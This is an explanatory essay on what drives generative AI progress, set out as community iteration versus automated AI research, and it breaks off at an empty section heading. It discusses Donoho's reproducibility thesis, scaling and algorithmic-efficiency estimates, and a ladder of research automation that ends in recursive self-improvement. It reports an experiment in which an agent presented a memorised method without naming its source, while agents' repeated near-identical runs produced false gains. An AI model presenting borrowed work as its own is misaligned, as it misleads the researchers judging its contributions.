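# What drives the pace of generative AI progress: community iteration or automated research

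## The question, and what would count as an answer

Generative AI systems produce text, program code, images, sound or video on request. The two best-known kinds are language models, which write text and code, and image generators, which turn a description into a picture. Both have improved quickly, and there are two competing explanations for the speed. The first is community iteration, in which many people in different organisations propose, test, share and discard methods, data and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models), and each builds on what others published. The statistician David Donoho, for instance, attributes the pace to shared data, shared code and public contests. The second is automated research, in which AI systems now do part of the research on their own successors and may come to do all of it. Under either explanation, computing power is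 a third source of progress, since more chips allow both larger models and more trial runs.

Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. If people set the pace, it rises when companies hire more researchers and buy more computers, and levels off when they stop. If AI systems set the pace, each advance can speed up the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that one generation of models takes twelve months of work, and each generation makes work on the next one and a half times as fast. Later generations then take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on, and the infinite series, including the first generation, adds up to three years. But if six of the twelve months go to training runs whose length depends on the supply of chips, and better AI researchers cannot shorten those runs, later generations take 10 months, then 8.7, and never less than 6, so the pace at most doubles.

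I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the runaway version in 1964, writing that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts this history. The argument needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this thesis alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which means roughly how much better the next mind is when the current one works on designing it.

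Nobody has measured those returns well enough to settle the question. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used training method and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau. Their views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so both sides could look at the same new data and still disagree.

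### How developers make a model

Work on a model starts with an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Most language models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many image generators use diffusion, in which the model learns to remove noise from spoiled pictures until it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Theory is little help in predicting which variant of an architecture will do best, so researchers try many and run ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes.

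The data come next. Language models train on web pages, books and program code, while image generators train on captioned pictures. Developers have to decide which material to keep and how often to repeat the good parts. They often decide by training small models on different collections and comparing the models' scores.

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next word in a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the real word, adjusts the parameters to make the real word slightly more likely, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, models develop sophisticated capabilities from this process alone. The same paper put the cost of developing the most capable models of its day in the tens of millions of pounds, and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions.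 Developers can't afford to repeat the full process just to compare two settings, so they do most of their trial and error in small runs and use the best settings in the large one. The whole question therefore depends on distinguishing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, from experiment compute, the computing power used for trial runs.

A freshly pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers post-train it to do so. They show the model worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a request, a scoring rule grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Image generators can also be post-trained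 this way.

During post-training, the model tries different answers while researchers try different scoring rules and sets of tasks. Both are trial and error, but only the researchers' part counts as AI research. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, makes a related point in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). He says that computer systems have been refining their performance in response to feedback for decades, and that it is much harder to build an AI that can do the research needed to create a more powerful successor.

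In the last step, evaluation, developers run candidate models on benchmarks, pick a version to release, and carry the changes that raised the scores into the next model. A poor benchmark can therefore misdirect a whole line of work.

### From community iteration to recursive self-improvement

People or AI systems can carry out the trial and error in all these stages, in public or in private. The possible arrangements form a scale, with community iteration at the low end. The transformer is an example of community iteration. Its inventors published it, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and researchers in many organisations have since altered its components and kept the changes that helped.

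The next level is in-house iteration, in which people inside one company do the same trial and error but keep the results private. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, data and training method from its 2023 technical report on the model. Outsiders could use GPT-4 but could not build on the experiments behind it.

In AI-assisted research, people set the questions and judge the results while AI systems do part of the work. Much of that work now falls to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that the company's agents succeed without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. OpenAI made these measurements itself and concludes from them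 that people remain central to AI development.

Automated research begins when an AI system proposes, runs and selects experiments without a person deciding each step. In a small example from 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training was assigned to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. According to Live Science, it tried different training techniques over four rounds and used the results to change how it approached the next experiments. The model's benchmark performance rose modestly. Automation at this level can be quite narrow, since A-Evolve-Training chose its own experiments but not the model or the goal of improving it.

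The top rung is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with no human work needed. There is no public example of this. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, told the prime minister in a letter that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

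"AI wrote the code" and "AI designed its successor" are different claims, although headlines often conflate them. Writing code is one task within AI-assisted research. Designing a successor also requires someone or something to decide what to try, which results to believe and what to build next. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, says that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A company could have a more autonomous system that it has not disclosed.

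The available accounts agree with RAND's, though. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs CSET, gives a similar account in Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She says companies are using AI in more and more parts of their research process, rather than asking a model to improve itself. She adds that the companies say their work is speeding up, which many insiders believe and many outsiders doubt.

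Loose use of the term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. The AI Security Institute reserves it for full automation with no human intervention. OpenAI defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", which covers a researcher who asks an agent to fix a bug. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, repeats the statement, but it is unremarkable under OpenAI's definition. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay whose author works at OpenAI, tries to clarify the term by distinguishing weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion requires only that a technology be a key input to its own production, as iron tools are to making iron. Plenty of technologies meet that condition, and it does not imply an explosion.

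### Progress, pace and the rise in pace

"What drives AI progress?" can mean what produced the progress so far, what produces today's pace, or what caused the recent acceleration. These three questions can have different answers.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and now gain 15. Staff and computing power stayed the same, and only the AI tools changed. The tools then account for all of the increase in pace, a third of the current pace, and very little of the total score, most of which the company had accumulated before then. "AI is driving progress" and "people did nearly all of this" could both be right about this company.

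OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents could complete 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 46% by October. Since AI still failed at about three-quarters of these tasks in the spring of 2026, it cannot have done most of the research in 2020 or 2023. AI did make a more limited contribution earlier by generating training data for other models, but people devised the methods for doing so and decided to use them.

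The rise in pace is harder to explain, because many things change at once in a company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Sceptics cited by Hyperdimensional replied that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster.

### Four tests for each case

Breaking research into steps helps to place a case on the ladder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI may do any of these steps while people do the others. This division leads to three questions about any improvement: who proposed the idea, who tested it, and who chose what to keep. A fourth question, about cause, is what would have happened without them, because an idea that other groups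 were about to publish adds less to the pace of progress than its success suggests.

An experiment by the research institute Epoch AI shows why one test is not enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that they gave two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models) and no internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

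The agents ran their own tests and nominally proposed their own methods, but Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods it already had access to. The agents did worst at choosing what to keep. Both models repeated near-identical training runs, so random variation made a useless method look better, and people had to find and remove the false gains. The baseline and the SDPO paper provide an unusually clear comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

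A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but Owen and Bye conclude that it had probably memorised the SDPO paper, since it started from a partial reimplementation of the method and never mentioned its source. Anyone who looked only at who wrote and ran the code would have credited Astra, even though the idea came from the SDPO paper. The evaluation covers a single task with one comparison paper, so it is weak evidence about how agents perform on other kinds of research, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving.

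Selection need not remain with people. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The task was limited, since somebody had already written down both ideas, but it required some of the judgement that current accounts assign to people.

Outside such experiments, the tests are hard to apply because records are missing. Sarma and colleagues found that neither the leading laboratories nor the hardware vendors systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. CSET likewise describes public knowledge as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Benchmarks do not fill the gap because they mostly measure software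 engineering, not the generation and ranking of ideas, according to Chan and colleagues. Their proposed remedies include staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and randomised comparisons of work with and without AI. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require laboratories to publish such indicators.

Open projects are much easier to judge because their code histories and papers often show who proposed a change and when, and anyone with enough chips can rerun the test. Company announcements tend to cover who wrote the code, but outsiders have to infer where the ideas came from and what the same staff and chips would have achieved without AI.

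## Donoho's explanation: shared data, shared code and public contests

*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) is the fullest statement of the community explanation. It attributes AI's rapid progress to the sharing of data and code and the public contests that machine learning researchers took up in the 2010s. Donoho, who teaches at Stanford University, wrote the paper for a 2023 conference session on the next fifty years of data science, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in 2024 with 16 commentaries and his reply. AI agents did very little research in 2023, so his argument covers progress up to then and does not address what has caused the faster pace since.

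Donoho thinks people who talk of an approaching "AI singularity", a popular name for Good's intelligence explosion, misread what happened. He also thinks such talk suits the large technology companies, because it makes AI progress look like something only their laboratories can produce.

### The argument, premise by premise

Donoho uses "data sharing" to mean public datasets that anyone can download without asking. Code sharing means publishing everything another researcher needs to rerun the entire computation exactly. A contest, or "competitive challenge", has a public dataset, a fixed scoring rule, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard. Scientists had wanted all of this for decades, and Donoho's first premise is that cloud computing and services such as GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face made it routine, so that researchers can fetch what they need with one line of code.

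Contests of this kind are older than the internet. In the late 1950s the engineer Bill Highleyman gathered data and shared it with other researchers, who in effect competed on it. The formal version, often called the common task method, dates from the mid-1980s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for contests in speech and face recognition, and the organisers fixed the scoring rule in advance, so picking a winner took no judgement. The linguist Mark Liberman has described how entrants changed their models, submitted them and tried again in quick succession. Statisticians of Donoho's generation set challenges to understand a dataset. Donoho, who gathered the data for a 1983 challenge, admits he did not foresee how much researchers could achieve by trying to improve a single score.

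The second premise is that, with the three practices together, repeating and altering someone else's experiment takes almost no effort. A researcher who hears of a new result can download the data and code, rerun the experiment within minutes, change one component and compare the scores. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. Under the older standard, scientists published some of their code and described the rest in prose. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps, and if the attempt failed, they could not easily tell whose mistake it was.

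Donoho claims that fields with all three practices speed up, and that two are not enough. Researchers who share data and code but have no contest lack an agreed measure of improvement, so they don't focus on the same problem. In the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, competitors had common data and a leaderboard but did not generally share code, so they could see a rival's score but not build on the method behind it. Clinical researchers often publish their algorithms and results but keep patient records private, so outsiders have no data to run the algorithms on.

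Donoho says that when a field has all three, the time needed to repeat one result drops to nearly zero, and so does the time the whole field takes to adopt a better method. This is his "reproducibility singularity". He takes the idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who dated the singularity to the point where the interval between notable events vanishes, but leaves out the rest of Kurzweil's forecast.

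Donoho's last premise is that machine learning adopted the three practices more fully than any other field. He concludes that these practices, rather than an approaching AI singularity, explain the progress in vision, language and game playing. He argues that without them, far fewer people could have contributed, and doubts about one another's results would have slowed those who did.

### The loop at work in the ImageNet contest

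The yearly ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017 and set off the deep learning boom, illustrates the mechanism. Organisers gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and household objects. The entrants' programs had to label new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, since a picture may show several things, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains that in such contests entrants may do anything with the training data, and only the score on the test data counts.

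| Year | Winning entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features, whereas AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its own. It was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that slides small filters across a picture, and it had eight layers of adjustable parameters. Its inventors trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. The runner-up that year had an error of 26%.

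Krizhevsky released his code, other groups rebuilt the network in free software, and contest entrants began to alter it. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what AlexNet's filters responded to, found that the first layer was too coarse, and lowered the error by giving it smaller filters that moved in finer steps. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the photo-labelling contest in 2013. Google's 2014 entry had 22 layers and ran filters of several sizes side by side. Very deep networks had by then proved harder to train. Microsoft's team solved this for the 2015 contest with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers around the block, which let them train a network with 152 layers. The transformer, introduced two years later, has the same kind of shortcut around each of its parts, and today's language models still use these shortcuts.

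People did all the work that matters for assigning credit here. Entrants at universities and companies proposed changes and tested them on public data, the organisers scored them, and the rest of the field decided which to keep by copying them. Without AlexNet, another team might well have made the same jump within a year or two, since a Swiss group's convolutional networks, also running on graphics chips, had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011.

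Donoho goes much further. He thinks the same practices would have produced similar gains with other methods even if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, nor transformers in 2017. His evidence is that a more mathematically transparent network, described in 2020, matches AlexNet's gain on the 2012 contest. Had someone entered it in 2012, he argues, money and talent would have gone into improving its descendants. That is possible, but the network came eight years later, after much research on deep learning, and matching AlexNet does not show that its descendants would have improved on it as ResNet improved on AlexNet.

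### What the commentators accepted and disputed

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, agrees with Donoho in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024) that shared code, public data and focused goals helped, and thinks every reduction in friction is worth having. But he says these practices also spread ideas "that would have been developed anyway". On that view, sharing would still raise the pace of progress by making good ideas arrive and spread sooner, even though it isn't their source.

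His main objection is that a result can be reproducible and still be bad science. He also doubts that machine learning follows the practices as faithfully as Donoho suggests, because colleagues in computer science complain that they cannot reproduce much of the work at leading conferences. He blames incentives. A professor may supervise many students who each need several breakthroughs a year, and the easy way to get one is to tune a method to a particular problem and leave the tuning out of the paper.

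Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher and another of the 16 commentators, holds a view closer to Donoho's. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) says that machine learning has thrived on frictionless reproducibility. He compares the process to distributed optimisation, in which many computers search for a better solution at once and share what they find. He thinks nobody has properly explained why the process works so well, and complains that people around the field would rather invent more statistical tests than find out.

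Some of the others put their view in the title, as Gelman's list in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* shows. Matan Gavish sides with the conclusion in *A Familiar, Invisible Engine Is Driving the AI Revolution*, though he is hardly an independent witness, having worked with Donoho on reproducible computing for years. Lorena Barba's *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction* goes against the premise that the practices have matured. Juliana Freire asks whether the effect can scale beyond machine learning, which bears on the claim that any field would speed up. Peter Rousseeuw took up the counterfactual, under the title *An Alternate History for Machine Learning?*

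Evidence supports Barba's doubt. Two years after AlexNet, *OpenML* (2014), a paper about a platform for sharing experiments, reported that researchers often could not rerun machine learning studies because code and data were missing. A decade later, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) reported that only a third of researchers share their data and even fewer share source code. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) describe a widespread worry about a "reproducibility crisis", and add that papers about it often leave unclear what they mean by "reproducibility".

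These findings show that machine learning as a whole is not frictionless, but Donoho needs only the claim that it has less friction than other fields, which may well be true. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis from psychology in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced. Averages may also be the wrong measure. Thousands of later papers built on ResNet and the transformer, so the pace depended much more on whether people could copy those few designs than on whether the typical conference paper came with working code.

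In the comments under Gelman (2023), *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms; division of labor*, a data scientist in industry made a different complaint. He saw plenty of frictionless software but almost no reproducibility, because his colleagues picked methods by how easy they were to install. One of his examples was Prophet, a forecasting package that he said was hugely popular but did badly in accuracy comparisons. Donoho agreed, and replied that this was why he considers contests essential. His own paper has a similar example of code spreading because it was convenient, without an agreed score to judge it by. Seurat, a package for analysing the activity of genes in single cells, was quickly and widely adopted in biology, mainly because it was easy to use and drew attractive plots.

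Researchers can raise their contest scores without improving at much else. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist whose remarks Gelman included in the post, agreed that the practices had helped machine learning but found it hard to tell how much of the success was overfitting to standard benchmarks. She had just seen a researcher's graph showing that models' certified robustness, their provable resistance to small malicious changes in the input, had barely improved in seven or eight years.

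Donoho formally replied to the commentators in *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* (2024). A reader who commented on *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* said the rejoinder emphasises the social and community side of data science. The same reader called Donoho's paper and many of the responses naive, because companies have strong commercial reasons to keep code secret and the law often protects data from being shared.

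### Cheap replication or cheap computing?

Another commenter under Gelman's 2023 post raised the most obvious rival explanation, that computing power, larger datasets and the nature of the problems drove most of the progress. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because sharing and computing both became much easier in the same years, and AlexNet depended on both. By Donoho's own rough estimate, the world's computing budget grew about 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began, and better hardware and software for numerical work added another factor of 1,000.

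Donoho answered that contests had delivered "again and again across decades", long before anyone trained giant models. He cites work on faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text, where contests took older techniques from poor results to human-level ones. This is decent evidence that contests work without enormous computers, although ordinary computers also got faster over those decades. It is weaker evidence for all three practices together, because some of the DARPA contests let entrants keep their code secret. Donoho says such contests are incompatible with frictionless reproducibility.

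CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is a difficult case for Donoho's explanation. It began in 1994, and Donoho says that it has followed all three practices rigorously and brought gradual improvement. The big jump came when Google's DeepMind entered with new machine learning methods and what he calls "overwhelming computational resources". DeepMind still relied on decades of public protein data and a scoring system that other people had built. But the jump took more than twenty years and a wealthy new entrant, which suggests that the three practices are not sufficient for rapid progress.

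The two causes may also be impossible to separate. Suppose that trying a variant of someone else's experiment takes ten days to set up and one day to compute. If shared code removes the set-up time, a researcher can run eleven times as many trials. Computers that are ten times faster, without shared code, raise the number by only 9%. With both changes, a trial takes a tenth of a day and the researcher can run 110 times as many. Most of the benefit of faster computers therefore appears only after sharing has removed the set-up time, so any division of the 110-fold gain between the two causes would be arbitrary.

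If setup instead takes one day and computing takes ten, shared code raises the number of trials by only 10%, while computers that are ten times faster multiply it by 5.5. Donoho's explanation should therefore work best where a trial needs little computing but a lot of work to reconstruct, as many image experiments did in the 2010s. It should work worst for a full training run of a large language model, which outsiders could not afford to repeat even with all the code.

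Donoho does not offer a proper test of his explanation, which would compare similar fields that gained the same computing power but differed in how much they shared. He gives examples from different fields without measuring their rates of progress, and fields did not adopt the practices at random. A contest is much easier to set up for labelling photographs than for predicting how patients will fare, and the features that make a problem easy to score may also make it easier for machines to learn.

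### Large companies and closed models

Language models at first fit the theory well. Researchers had large public collections of text, published architectures, downloadable models and popular contests. Donoho regards ChatGPT and GPT-4 as products of this whole field more than of one company. By 2023, however, the leading developers had stopped publishing their data and training code. Donoho calls this a throwback to older, worse habits, but makes an exception for Meta, which had released its Llama models and the widely used PyTorch software.

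Donoho does not accept that the large companies have a lasting monopoly. He attributes their lead to "brutal scaling", putting ever more computing power into ever larger models, and he expected this approach to reach a limit. He points to graphs on which performance improves as a power of the resources spent, with an exponent close to zero. If the error falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, for example, halving it takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much computing power. Donoho thought that training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold, and that a worldwide community of open researchers would catch up. He cites a leaked memo in which a Google employee wrote of the company, "we have no moat", and takes this to mean that other groups will soon surpass whatever one laboratory achieves.

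This forecast has not held up so far. Three years later, the most capable models are still closed, and companies have kept increasing their spending on computing. A model that anyone can download also falls well short of the openness Donoho describes. Recht points out that researchers can learn only so much from adjusting such a model when they don't know what its developer trained it on.

The explanation of past progress does not depend on the forecast, and closed developers still use public research even when they contribute little to it. But they do raise the question of how many people have to take part. Donoho's mechanism requires researchers to see one another's data, code and scores, which employees of a large laboratory can do without making any of it public. If rapid progress needed a wide public community, the best models should have improved more slowly once their developers stopped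 publishing, yet METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice the earlier rate. In-house iteration with a lot of computing power seems able to replace much of the public exchange, at least for companies that can build on what that exchange has already produced.

Donoho considered automated research in the limited form that existed in 2023. Once a complete experiment is available as code, he notes, software can add a processing step before or after it, or vary its settings, and keep whichever version scores best. He says that much of machine learning research already consisted of such changes and that programs had begun to search for them. He even says that the steep gains of the previous decade might approximate the runaway improvement that I. J. Good imagined. But he expected only small gains from automation. Machines would "painlessly and rapidly mine out the value of each human-supplied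 idea", and people would still choose which kinds of model were worth searching. Unlike the programs in his examples, the agents of 2026 can also write and test new training methods, but they still work by altering code that someone has made available and checking the result against a fixed score.

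## How much progress came from computing power and how much from ideas

Researchers separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods by estimating how much a model's extra training compute would have improved it if the methods had stayed the same. They credit the rest of the improvement to better methods and data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which compounds to a one-million- to ten-millionfold increase per decade. The paper adds that figures are scarce for models trained since 2024.

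### How the calculation works

The calculation starts from a scaling law, a formula for how performance rises with training compute when nothing else changes. Researchers fit it to models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. They then work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a newer model, and divide that by the compute the newer model actually used. The result is the efficiency factor:

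effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

Suppose that with 2023 methods, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A 2025 model uses ten times as much compute as its 2023 predecessor and scores 25 points higher. The extra compute accounts for 10 of those 25 points. To gain the other 15 with 2023 methods, the developer would have needed a further 32-fold increase in compute (10<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 32). The efficiency factor is therefore about 32 over two years, or 5.6 per year, and effective compute has grown about 320-fold (10 × 32).

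A small error in the scaling law changes the answer a lot. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points instead of 10, then compute explains only 8 points of the gain. The other 17 points would have taken 133 times as much compute, and the yearly figure doubles to 11.5.

Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In both fields, the remainder includes whatever the researcher did not measure. In AI, it includes better training data and training on material that resembles the benchmarks, as well as new algorithms.

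### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of this kind for image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, led two of the main estimates for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Over the whole period, better methods multiplied efficiency by about 22,000, while training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Because these gains multiply, their shares are calculated in orders of magnitude, which attributes 38% of the growth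 in effective compute to methods and 62% to computing power. The yearly figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times according to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

That estimate measured performance only by how well models predict text. Benchmarks cover more abilities, but each is useful only for a short time, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as enough other models were tested on both. Epoch's capability index, the ECI, is a rescaled version of this capability measure.

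They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. But the plausible range is from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models on their own imply 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain.

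The highest of the main estimates, about 60 times a year, comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The team's estimate, published in December 2025, is of catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up can take much less compute than going first. A later developer knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post by Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and needed 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and the 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. Catch-up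 progress can therefore be rapid even when progress at the frontier is much slower.

The statistical methods also have weaknesses. Catch-up estimates often rely on a few models at each level of performance, and a few estimates have produced absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, argued that this assumption could seriously distort the result, and Ho accepts in a post for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the rate in his paper.

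Agreement between estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, discusses three estimates that all fall between 3x and 4x per year, and points out that two concern the cost of training models and one concerns the cost of running them.

Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, methods and data account for 42% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 60% when it improves 10-fold. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether compute or methods and data contributed more, but it is unlikely that either contributed almost nothing.

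### Two ideas account for most of the measured gain

The efficiency factor combines all improvements in methods, so it does not show whether they came from thousands of small changes or a few big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by retraining small language models with old and new components. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

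The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A gain of 2 means the newer component reaches the target with half the compute.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
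| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05× |

The gains shrink further when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern transformer with older versions. The results of testing each replacement alone implied a combined 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss with all four was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that testing one change at a time exaggerates its value because an old component works badly among modern ones.

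The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of recurrent network before 2017, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. In this small test, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Even after the team added generous published estimates for improvements it did not test, such as better data, the total gain was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

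The team found most of the missing gain in scaling experiments, in which they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. In each family, the avoidable part of the loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Every tenfold increase in an LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage of switching to a transformer. Transformers with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements since 2017 barely changed how quickly loss falls with compute.

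The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase both by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute. Kaplan's team had misjudged the balance partly because they tested models that were too small.

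Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute used for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, better-balanced training for 3.7-fold, and all the other changes they included for 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. Counted in factors of ten, as before, the move to transformers makes up 72% of the total gain, and better-balanced training brings that to 88%.

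The exact figures are very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, and Ho objects in a post for Epoch AI that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, although the two big changes still account for most of it. The calculated gain from better balance assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models only the developers know whether they did. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap between them.

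Still, the result counts against the idea that progress came mostly from many small improvements to the architecture. People at a few large companies came up with both big changes, and other developers only had to copy them.

### Ideas that need computing power to work

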